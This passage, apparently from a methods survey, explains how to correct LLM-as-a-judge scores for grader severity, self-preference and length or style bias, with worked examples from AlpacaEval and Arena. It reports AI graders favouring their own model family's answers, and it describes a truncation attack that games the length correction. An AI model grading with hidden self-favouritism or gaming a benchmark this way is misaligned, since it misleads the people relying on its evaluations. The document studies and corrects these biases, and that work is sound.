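Many-facet Rasch measurement, which John Linacre set out in 1989, is the standard tool in educational testing for handling harsh and lenient examiners. The model has one term for a grader's severity and another for the quality of each response, so an analyst can simulate grades without the severity term and keep the graders' agreement about individual outputs.

The two models are otherwise similar, but their severity estimates are not interchangeable. The ordered logistic model measures severity by its effect on the chance of a given grade or lower, while the Rasch model measures it by its effect on the relative chance of two neighbouring grades.

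They also differ in whether they can detect a faulty scale. Dubois and colleagues force the cutpoints into ascending order, but Rasch thresholds can come out in the wrong order, which is a sign that graders aren't using the grades as a scale of increasing quality. When nine language models rated social media comments on ten aspects of hate speech, Sachdeva and Boudol found that the thresholds for three aspects (dehumanisation, violence and genocide) had no overall order. The models still agreed well on violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, even though the scale wasn't working properly.

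Sachdeva and Boudol also show how to measure severity against a human standard instead of the average grader. They first fitted the statistical model to human ratings from a collection of 50,070 comments and 11,143 raters, which gave each comment a hatefulness score and each survey item a difficulty. They then held those values fixed and estimated only the severities and thresholds of the language models. All nine language models were less severe than the median human, which on this scale means they tended to rate comments as more hateful.

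Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52. Replacing an automatic grader with a more capable one will therefore probably change the severity of the grading. Severity can also depend on the prompt. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the survey items, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful rating over the one just below it fell by a factor of 1.84.

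One severity value per grader was not enough to describe these differences. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for every combination of model and survey item, and 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their overall severity predicted, and were mostly more reluctant to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Subtracting a model's overall severity would leave its ratings too high on the general label and too low on the extreme items.

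Severity can also vary with the quality of the work. Sunkavalli's graders scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because an essay can be in the top fifth because its human score happened to be too high, and any other grader will then tend to score it lower.

To avoid the artefact, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two trained people had marked independently, sorting the essays by the first person's scores and comparing the automatic graders' scores with the second person's. The automatic graders were still relatively harsher on better essays in two sets, but the third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse. Whether a single severity term is adequate therefore depends on the task. An analyst with two independent human grades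 per answer can repeat this test.

Rasch analysts also check how well the model fits before interpreting severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits human and automatic graders separately and reports the typical error in predicting a grade. It also tests whether the differences between outputs are large compared with the measurement error, and whether the graders use all five grades. Rasch analysts treat a poor fit as information about the graders or the scale, while a statistician using the ordered logistic model would more often add a term to it.

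### When severity changes a ranking

If each grader marks the same share of every model's answers, a constant difference in severity can't change the ranking of the averages, because all the models gain or lose the same amount. An uneven division of work can reverse the ranking, as it did with the expert and grader A. Suppose models X and Y deserve averages of 7.0 and 6.5. One grader is a point too harsh and marks 80% of X's answers and 20% of Y's. The other is a point too lenient and marks the rest. X would be expected to average 6.4 and Y 7.1.

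| | Harsh grader's average | Lenient grader's average | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 6.0 | 8.0 | 0.8 × 6.0 + 0.2 × 8.0 = 6.4 |
| Model Y | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 × 5.5 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 7.1 |

Y appears to lead by 0.7 points, although both graders put X 0.5 points ahead. The distortion is the difference between the harsh grader's shares for the two models multiplied by the severity gap, or 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points. This exceeds X's 0.5-point lead, so the order reverses. With these two graders, X stays ahead only if the shares differ by less than 25 percentage points, because 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. An analyst can calculate the distortion before fitting anything. If it is much smaller than the gaps between the models, correcting for severity is unlikely to change their order.

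Grades that reach the end of the scale can make a ranking wrong even when graders divide the work equally. If X deserves two 7s and Y deserves a 10 and a 5, Y should lead by an average of 7.5 to 7. A grader who is two points too lenient gives X two 9s but gives Y a 10 and a 7, because the 10 can't rise. X then leads by 9 to 8.5, and subtracting two points from every recorded grade would still leave X ahead. An ordered logistic model can allow for the ceiling, but it has to use the other grades to estimate how good the top-graded answers were.

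*Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a nearly even division. Each of 12 language models wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and graded every model's answers from 1 to 10. The ranking excludes the grades that models gave themselves, leaving 55,440 grades. The models differed markedly in severity, and the team corrected for this in two ways. One rescaled each grader's grades to the same average and spread. The other used an additive model with a term for every answer and every grader.

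Neither correction changed the ranking much. The Spearman correlation between the raw and corrected rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.979 for the rescaling and 0.993 for the additive model. No model moved by more than two places under the rescaling or one place under the additive model, and the top five stayed in the same order. On the 257 questions with a complete set of grades, the rescaling did not change the ranking.

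The design explains most of this stability. Each model was graded by the other 11, so any two models shared ten graders. The only built-in unevenness is that no model grades its own answers. A model that grades one point more harshly than all the others therefore lowers each rival's average by 1/11, or about 0.09 points, and leaves its own unchanged. The higher-ranked models tended to grade more harshly, but an advantage of this size seldom changes a ranking.

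The result therefore doesn't imply that severity is harmless when each grader sees a different selection of answers. It is also weak evidence that the ranking is right. Converting the same grades into pairwise results and calculating Elo ratings, the system used in chess, produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.755 with the original, so the method of combining grades affected the ranking far more than severity did.

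Sunkavalli also found no reliable change in a ranking after correcting for severity, but that ranking was of the graders, by their agreement with human scores. The result is not evidence about whether severity changes the order of the models under evaluation.

When results depend on a pass mark, however, a harsh grader can fail good work even if it marks everything. On the Portuguese essays, Amazon's Nova Lite scored 148 points below the human average. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failed with Nova Lite. Sunkavalli estimated the grader's severity from 100 essays with human scores and added the difference to its other scores. Wrongful fails fell to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16% because the addition lifted weak essays over the mark. The grader still misclassified about a quarter of the essays, because adding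 a constant can't correct its disagreement with the human scores about which essays were better.

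## Removing a grader's preference for particular models

Self-preference raises only some models' grades, so unlike severity, it can reorder a ranking even when every grader grades every answer and no grade reaches the end of the scale. Suppose models X and Y deserve 7.0 and 7.3, and the only grader comes from X's family and adds 0.7 points to X's grades. X then averages 7.7 and ranks first. Adding two neutral graders cuts the bonus in X's average to 0.7 / 3 = 0.23 points, which puts Y ahead again, but by only 0.07. A model with no grader from its own family gets no such bonus, so a panel drawn from the largest developers can put other developers' models at a disadvantage.

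Recent models still show the effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a grader ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven graders did. All eight favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Removing the scoring criteria did not eliminate the effect, and showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.094 positions. The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

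### What two self-preferring graders reveal

Suppose two models grade their own and each other's answers, with these averages:

| | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Grader B | 6.5 | 6.7 | −0.2 |

Each grader puts its own model first. Assume that every average is a simple sum:

grade = quality of the model + severity of the grader + bonus if the model is the grader's own

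Subtracting one grade from the other within a row removes that grader's severity and leaves two equations:

true gap + A's bonus = 1.0

true gap − B's bonus = −0.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A's bonus + B's bonus = 1.2. The two bonuses can't be determined separately from the records, because there are two equations and three unknowns. Grading more answers would make the four averages more precise but would not add a third equation.

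If neither bonus is negative, the true gap is between −0.2 (if A's bonus accounts for the whole 1.2) and 1.0 (if B's does). The two graders' scores therefore don't show which model is better. Averaging them gives A a lead of 0.4, which is correct only if both bonuses are 0.6.

A neutral third grader supplies the missing equation. If it puts A ahead by 0.3, A's bonus is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 and B's is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The third grader may be harsh or lenient, because only the gap between its two grades enters the calculation. But it must not lean towards either model. If it does, its lean passes straight into all three estimates:

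| Third grader's lean | True gap | A's bonus | B's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 towards A | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 towards A | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| None | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 towards B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The bonuses still add up to 1.2 in every row, so the error would not be detectable from the grades. If the bias towards A is more than 0.3, B is the better model. Adding a fourth grader helps if it disagrees with the third, since at least one of them must then be biased. If they agree, they may share the same bias.

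A grader with a different brand name may still favour a model if both were built on the same base model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of graders that handle images as well as text, measured how models built on Qwen treated one another and found favouritism in nine of 12 scores. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because 12 coin tosses produce nine or more heads about 7% of the time. An analyst choosing a third grader should still check which base model it came from.

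### Comparing graders on the same answers

When a grader scores its own model higher than others, the gap can reflect the model's quality as well as favouritism, so treating the whole gap as self-preference is an error. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this error for four older families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One grader from each family compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. The table shows the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half.

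| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Own grader's support for the family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Same grader's support for the other families | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Other graders' support for the family | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Apparent bias, comparing models | 16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Apparent bias, comparing graders | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |

Comparing different graders' scores for the same family's answers removes the effect of answer strength. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi graders were equally biased, and bias across the four families ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing each grader's scores for different families' answers instead makes the Qwen grader look heavily biased and the Yi grader fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Across the families, the bias measured this way had a correlation of 0.95 with answer strength.

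Even the better measure depends on how the other graders behave. When the Gemma grader favours Gemma, it gives Llama fewer wins, which makes the Llama grader appear more biased towards Llama than it is. If each grader's extra wins for its own family come equally from the other three families, the published figures imply a bonus of only about 1.3 points for the Llama grader and 6 to 7 points for the others. Most of Llama's 3.4 points would then come from the other graders' favouritism. The same applies to the doctors' questions. If all eight graders were equally biased, each would raise its own answer by about 1.07 positions, and the rest of the 1.22 would come from the other graders lowering that answer.

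Differences in severity also distort estimates of a grader's preference when the scores are numerical. In the two-grader example, grader A scores model A's answers 8.0 − 6.5 = 1.5 points higher than grader B does, and grader B scores model B's answers 7.0 − 6.7 = 0.3 points lower than grader A does. Grader B appears to mark its own answers down, although it gives them a 0.5-point bonus, because it is 0.8 points harsher than grader A on everything. Ansari and colleagues use rankings as their main measure, which avoids the problem because a harsh grader must still assign the same eight positions. An analyst with only scores should subtract each grader's severity before estimating its preference.

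### Adding grader-by-model terms to the regression

Dubois and colleagues deal with severity and self-preference together by adding a term for every combination of grader and model to their ordered logistic regression. Their simulated example has two models, a human grader and two automatic graders, each from the same family as one of the models. The term for grader A on model A was positive and the term for grader B on model A was negative, as expected under self-preference. But adding these terms improved the regression's predictions of the grades only slightly. The credible intervals for grader A's two terms, one per model, also partly overlapped, and Dubois and colleagues concluded that they would need more data for a firmer answer.

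Checking whether two intervals overlap is a poor test of whether two estimates differ. Suppose two independent estimates are 1.0 and 0, each with a standard error of 0.3. Their 95% intervals, 0.41 to 1.59 and −0.59 to 0.59, overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.17 to 1.83 and excludes zero. The analyst should instead compute the difference within each draw.

It also has to be the right difference. The fit doesn't force the grader-by-model terms to average zero, so they can absorb part of the real difference in quality between the models. Grader A's term for model A minus its term for model B may therefore include some merit. Two other combinations avoid this:

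(A on A − A on B) − (B on A − B on B) = A's bonus + B's bonus

(A on A − A on B) − (human on A − human on B) = A's bonus, if the human is neutral

These calculations are the same as in the two-grader example, except that they use the latent scale and give an interval around each result. To correct the scores, the analyst subtracts grader A's bonus from the latent scores behind its grades of model A, does the same for grader B and model B, and simulates new grades in the same way as in the severity correction. Setting all the grader-by-model terms to zero would be a mistake because it would also remove any real quality difference that the fit had included in them.

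### Measuring self-preference against human grades

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, applied a regression of this kind to real grades. Nine models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B, each answered 596 prompts, and then graded all 5,364 answers on up to six criteria such as completeness and logical correctness. Three trained people graded every answer too, and their average served as the reference standard. The regression was:

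automatic grade = baseline + severity + (slope × human grade) + self-preference + family preference + criterion + remainder

The slope accounts for a grader spreading its grades more or less widely than people do. In one of the paper's illustrations, the slope is 0.8 and the self-preference is 0.25. If people grade an answer at 0.5, the grader gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 if the grader wrote it itself.

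The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and graders from both families also favoured other models in their own family. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. Bonuses can therefore be negative, so the range of −0.2 to 1.0 in the two-grader example may not contain the true gap. The biases matter even though they looked small, because most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the bias.

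Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the estimated self-preference and family preference from the automatic grades. The correction should be separate for each criterion and type of task, because the estimates varied with both. For example, GPT models favoured themselves more on logical correctness than on most other criteria, so a single average correction would subtract too little for logical correctness and too much for others.

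Noise in the human grades is a more serious problem because it can make a fair grader look biased toward its own answers. Suppose a fair grader's own answers are one point better than the rest. If the human grades are so noisy that the fitted slope is 0.5 instead of 1, the regression attributes only half a point to quality and the other half to self-preference. The risk is real in this dataset, where Krippendorff's alpha among the human graders averaged only 0.28. All three gave the same grade 81% of the time, but when nearly every answer gets a high grade, this agreement is weak evidence of which answers are better. The main results still held when the team replaced the human grades with grades from an unrelated family of models.

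The regression also assumes that humans and automatic graders share any other biases. If a grader favors long answers more than people do and also writes long answers, the regression will count its length bias as self-preference. Adding a length term hardly changed the estimates here.

### Correcting without human grades

Two recent methods correct a grader using the other graders' judgments instead of people's. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Elo ratings, which rise with each win and fall with each loss. The usual update multiplies the difference between the actual and expected result by a fixed factor. UDA trains a small neural network to choose a different factor for each comparison and to soften the recorded win or loss. The network's inputs include how closely each answer resembles the grader's own answer to the same question, which is a possible sign of self-preference.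 Training pulls each grader's ratings towards the average of all the graders' ordinary Elo ratings.

The team trained UDA on 500 prompts, with ten models as both contestants and graders, and tested it on 100 new prompts that people had also judged. The spread between graders' ratings of the same model fell by 63.4%. The average correlation between a grader's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.651 to 0.812.

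The plain average of the ten graders' ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89, so averaging is the better choice when records from the full panel are available. UDA makes more sense for records from a single grader, if that grader's own answers were also recorded.

Zhang and colleagues also tested UDA without the comparisons to the grader's own answer. The graders agreed with each other slightly more than under full UDA, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.510, lower than before any correction. Greater agreement after a correction is therefore no evidence that the correction worked. The team acknowledges that UDA may reinforce any bias that most of the graders share.

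*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) targets biases that graders share. Its method examines which graders' scores rise and fall together across many outputs. It takes the strongest shared pattern to be quality and treats the weaker ones as distractions, such as length or style. It then estimates each output's quality from the strongest pattern alone. In one set of peer reviews, a weaker pattern had a correlation of 0.49 with text length.

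Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 small graders. They highlight a 26.8% reduction in error on the UltraFeedback dataset, but the comparison is with a majority vote, a crude way to combine numerical scores. The average error was 0.851 for the vote, 0.686 for a simple average and 0.623 for CARE, so CARE improved on simple averaging by about 9%. Accuracy also depended on which of CARE's two versions was used. On one dataset of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

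CARE is not designed to correct one grader's preference for one model, because the graders don't share that preference. It could even make family preference worse. If most graders come from one family, their shared preferences may be the strongest pattern in the data, and CARE would treat that pattern as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated outputs to identify the right pattern when there is reason to doubt the default.

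### Leaving out the related grader

A simpler check is to remove a grader and see whether models from the same company fall in the ranking. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) did this in *AlienBench* for a benchmark in which ten models describe imaginary alien creatures. Three graders (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) decide which of ten biological features differ in kind from those of Earth animals, giving a score from 0 to 10. Four of the ten models come from the same company as one of the graders.

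| Model | Grader removed | Rank with all graders | Rank without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10 |

Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen write in the main text that all four models kept their rank, but in their appendix Claude Opus 5.5 moves up a place. No model fell in either account, and they report no evidence of self-preference in the ranks.

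The test could hardly have detected favouritism toward the two GPT models. GPT-6 Luna was already last, so removing a grader could not lower its rank. GPT-6 Astra could only have fallen below Luna, and a grader that favoured the whole family would have raised both. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 0.36 points ahead of the next model. Since each grader contributes a third of the score, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed to add more than 1.08 points to Flash's score for its removal to lower Flash's rank, assuming the graders otherwise agreed. For Claude Opus 5.5 the threshold was about half a point. Comparing scores would have been more sensitive than comparing ranks. An analyst can check whether a grader scores the model from its own family further above the unrelated models than the other graders do.

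The same study also compared each grader's ranking of all ten models with the ranking from the other two graders. The correlations were 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.99 for GPT-5.4. With correlations this high, no single grader determines the ranking, but a grader could still move a related model up a place or two.

The grader's scores have to be removed for every model. Some evaluators drop only the scores that a grader gave its own model, which lets differences in grader severity affect the comparison again. In the two-grader example, model A would keep only grader B's 6.5 and model B only grader A's 7.0. Model B would lead by 0.5 because the harsher grader would be scoring only model A, although the neutral grader puts model B 0.3 behind.

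### Favouritism or merit

A grader may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with checkable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified because their answers were more often right. Unjustified self-preference persisted mainly on questions that the grader had answered badly.

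Some apparent favouritism may be confusion, since a grader that got a hard question wrong will probably struggle to grade answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a grader votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Comparing graders on the same answers deals with the simplest form of the objection, because if model A's answers are better, both graders should grade them higher. But grader A may recognise a merit that grader B misses, such as a correct step in a difficult proof. In the two-grader example, if an expert put model A ahead by a full point, that would show that grader A had no bonus and grader B's was 1.2, without any change in the grades that A and B gave. The records show that the graders disagree about each grader's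 own model, but measuring how much of that disagreement is favouritism requires an outside standard, such as checkable answers or competent human graders.

Awuni and colleagues applied such a standard to part of their data. Two researchers judged 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. If the graders favored their own model families because those models wrote better answers, adjusting for the human verdict should have shrunk the preference. Instead, on the 248 pairs that the team could match to all four graders, it rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. A preference of that size turns an even contest into a 59% win rate. This is good evidence that answer quality is not the main explanation, although the two researchers disagreed on a third of the pairs, so their verdicts will miss smaller differences in quality.

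Familiarity is a more likely cause. Text from their own family was easier for the graders to predict, and adding this predictability to the regression reduced the family preference by 61%. An analyst removing self-preference should leave predictability out of the regression, because controlling for it would hide most of the bias the correction is meant to subtract.

Human grades for the disputed models are therefore more useful than additional automatic ones. They should cover each model separately, because a self-preferring grader makes different errors on its own model's answers than on other models' answers. If no outside grades exist, the result for the two-grader example should be reported as the whole range from −0.2 to 1.0, along with the assumption that neither bonus is negative.

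## Removing the effect of length and style from win rates

Length is easier to study than self-preference because anyone with the stored outputs can measure it without a neutral grader. Its effect is harder to interpret, since a long answer may win because the grader favors length or because the answer contains more of what the user asked for, and the recorded preferences can look identical in both cases.

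The best-known correction is for AlpacaEval, in which the evaluated model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. An automatic grader, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. Yann Dubois and colleagues estimate what this rate would be if the two answers were equally long.

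### The AlpacaEval regression

They fit a logistic regression with three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the general gap in quality between the model and the baseline. The instruction term allows for the baseline being stronger on some tasks, such as coding, than on others. It multiplies a difficulty value for each instruction, shared by all models, by a slope for each model. The length term is:

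length term = length coefficient × tanh(length difference / standard deviation of the length differences)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1 and passes through 0:

| Length difference in standard deviations | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The first standard deviation of extra length adds 0.76 and the second adds only 0.20. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expect extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. The length term also can't exceed the coefficient, so one very long answer can't distort the fit much.

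The formula divides the length difference by its standard deviation but does not subtract the average difference, so zero still means equal length. Some software standardises variables by doing both. Zero would then mean the average length difference, and setting the term to zero would leave the effect of that difference in the result.

Suppose a model's length coefficient is 0.5 and its answer to an instruction is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38. If the model term is −0.4 and the instruction is of average difficulty, so that its term is 0, the predictions are:

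| | Log-odds | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| With the length term | −0.4 + 0.38 = −0.02 | 49.5% |
| Length term set to zero | −0.4 | 40.1% |

The model seemed level with the baseline before the correction, but is clearly behind after it. To get the benchmark score, the analyst repeats the second calculation for all 805 instructions and averages the win rates, not the log-odds. For example, two instructions with terms of +1 and −1 have corrected win rates of 64.6% and 19.8%, which average 42.2%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back would give 40.1%.

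Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so their win rates add up to 100% both before and after correction. The baseline's win rate against the model is therefore 50.5% raw and 59.9% corrected. A model compared with itself still gets 50%, because all three terms are zero. Dividing a win rate by length would break both properties. An analyst can add other features and keep both properties, provided that each feature is zero when the answers match and changes sign when they swap places.

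The fit runs in stages:

1. Fit all the models together, with every instruction slope fixed at 1, to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties and fit each model separately, to estimate its model term, length coefficient and instruction slope.
3. Set the length difference to zero, predict the win probability for each instruction, and average.

Because step 2 fits each model separately, adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old models' scores. Each model also gets its own length coefficient, estimated by comparing instructions where that model wrote relatively long answers with instructions where it wrote relatively short ones. As a check before step 3, the average prediction with the length term still included should be close to the recorded win rate.

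### Tests of the correction in 2024

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether a developer could still raise a model's score by changing the length of its answers. They prompted several models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The correction also raises most of the win rates, and a ten-point gap is a larger difference at 10% than at 50%, so the last column of the table gives the gap between the two prompts in log-odds.

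| Model | Raw win rate, concise to verbose | Corrected win rate, concise to verbose | Gap in log-odds, raw and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% | 1.80 and 0.39 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% | 0.72 and 0.01 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% | 1.16 and 0.67 |
| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% | 1.07 and 0.62 |

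The correction removed nearly all of the gap for Mixtral and most of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but only about 40% for the other two models. Some gap can remain even when the correction works, because a model that has to be concise may leave out something useful, and a correction for length alone should not compensate for that loss.

Correcting for length changed some models' win rates substantially on the March 2024 leaderboard. GPT-4 (version 0613) wrote answers averaging 1,140 characters, against 2,049 for the baseline, and its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained further averaged 2,616 characters, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 19.1 points to 0.2.

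The second test compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Across 38 models, the correction raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, repeated the comparison with other versions of the human ranking:

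| Human ranking | Correlation with raw AlpacaEval | Correlation with corrected AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, February 2024 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| Arena, August 2024, with more models | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| Arena, August 2024, itself adjusted for length | 0.917 | 0.969 |

By August, the correction barely improved agreement with the unadjusted human ranking, though it still helped a good deal when the human ranking was also adjusted for length. This would be expected if people also favor longer answers, since the correction then removes a bias that the automatic grader shares with voters. The original rise to 0.98 is therefore weaker evidence for the correction than it first appears.

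The last test measured the effect of the truncation attack. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The resulting set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the regression raised to 25.9%. Adding regularisation, the mild penalty on the length coefficient, lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the scores of models whose answers were not altered. The attack still more than tripled the score, so an evaluator should look for large gaps between raw and corrected win rates and read some of the answers from those cases.

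Two simpler corrections did less well overall. A length-balanced win rate is the unweighted average of a model's win rates when its answer is longer and when it is shorter. A length-normalised win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Correlation with Arena | Relative variation across the length prompts | Points gained by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
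| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The balanced rate is fragile because a few answers can make up half the score. If a model wins 60% of the 700 comparisons in which it wrote more and 30% of the 105 in which it wrote less, its raw win rate is 56% and its balanced rate is 45%. An attacker can exploit this by ensuring that the smaller group contains only wins.

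### Style control on human votes

People who vote on answers may like length and attractive formatting as well. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published rankings that control for both in August of that year. The method is in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. It extends the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength and treats the difference between two strengths as the log-odds that one beats the other:

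log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + (style coefficients × style differences)

The first version had four style features, namely the length in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For length, the difference is:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

On Arena's measure, answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 / 1,020 = 0.02, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60 = 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula treats the two pairs alike because it uses only the absolute difference. Arena's measure seems closer to how a reader would see the pairs, but it also gives 4,000 tokens against 2,000 the same value as 40 against 20.

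The fit estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together from all the votes, and the ranking then uses only the strengths. Suppose A's answers have 900 tokens and B's have 300, a difference of 0.5, and A wins 60% of the votes, which is log-odds of 0.41. If the length coefficient is 0.8, length accounts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the 0.41. That leaves a difference in strength of 0.01, so the two models are about equally strong.

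This method uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval gives each model its own. Votes on other models can therefore be used to estimate the shared coefficient, even if A's answers are always three times as long as B's. The method assumes that voters reward length equally in every model, so it applies the same correction even if A's extra text is useful and another model's is padding.

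Controlling for style in 2024 moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added the number of emoji and the tone of each response as features. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the responses into five tones, so this extension needed new model calls but no new votes. The team also ran a fit without the length and formatting features.

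| Feature | Coefficient with all features | Coefficient with only tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold passages | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

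If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the length coefficient of 0.2381 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of otherwise even contests. For headers, the figure would be 50.7%. Emoji had almost no effect.

The two columns also show that a style coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. The coefficient for a very positive tone is about a third smaller when length and formatting are included, presumably because enthusiastic responses also tend to be longer or more heavily formatted. An analyst who controls for tone alone would attribute some of the effect of length and formatting to tone.

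Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking after the full adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. But tone is sometimes part of the right answer. Very negative responses beat negative ones 65% of the time, and Chen and colleagues think this is probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun.

### Arena's leaderboard in late 2026

The site, now called Arena, still uses this regression. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend with extra features. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

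The main text leaderboard appears to apply style control by default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model its default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits the company to logging every change of method since July 2025, and the log up to late October 2026 contains no switch back for text. Anyone who quotes an Arena score should still say which version it comes from.

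The search exception is also a reason not to reuse coefficients from another task. If the effect of style differs between chat and search on one website, an analyst should estimate it again for each kind of task. Arena has published the software it uses, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists the style-controlled leaderboard among its examples.

Arena has since used the same regression to remove other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from one-model conversations that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena found that people in these votes favoured the response on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. It added a feature to the regression for each bias.

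### Padding or content

All these corrections remove whatever is correlated with length, and whether they should depends on what the extra text contains. In causal analysis, a mediator is a step through which a cause has its effect. Changing the model changes the length of the answers, and length may influence the grader, so length is a mediator between the choice of model and the grader's preference. A confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

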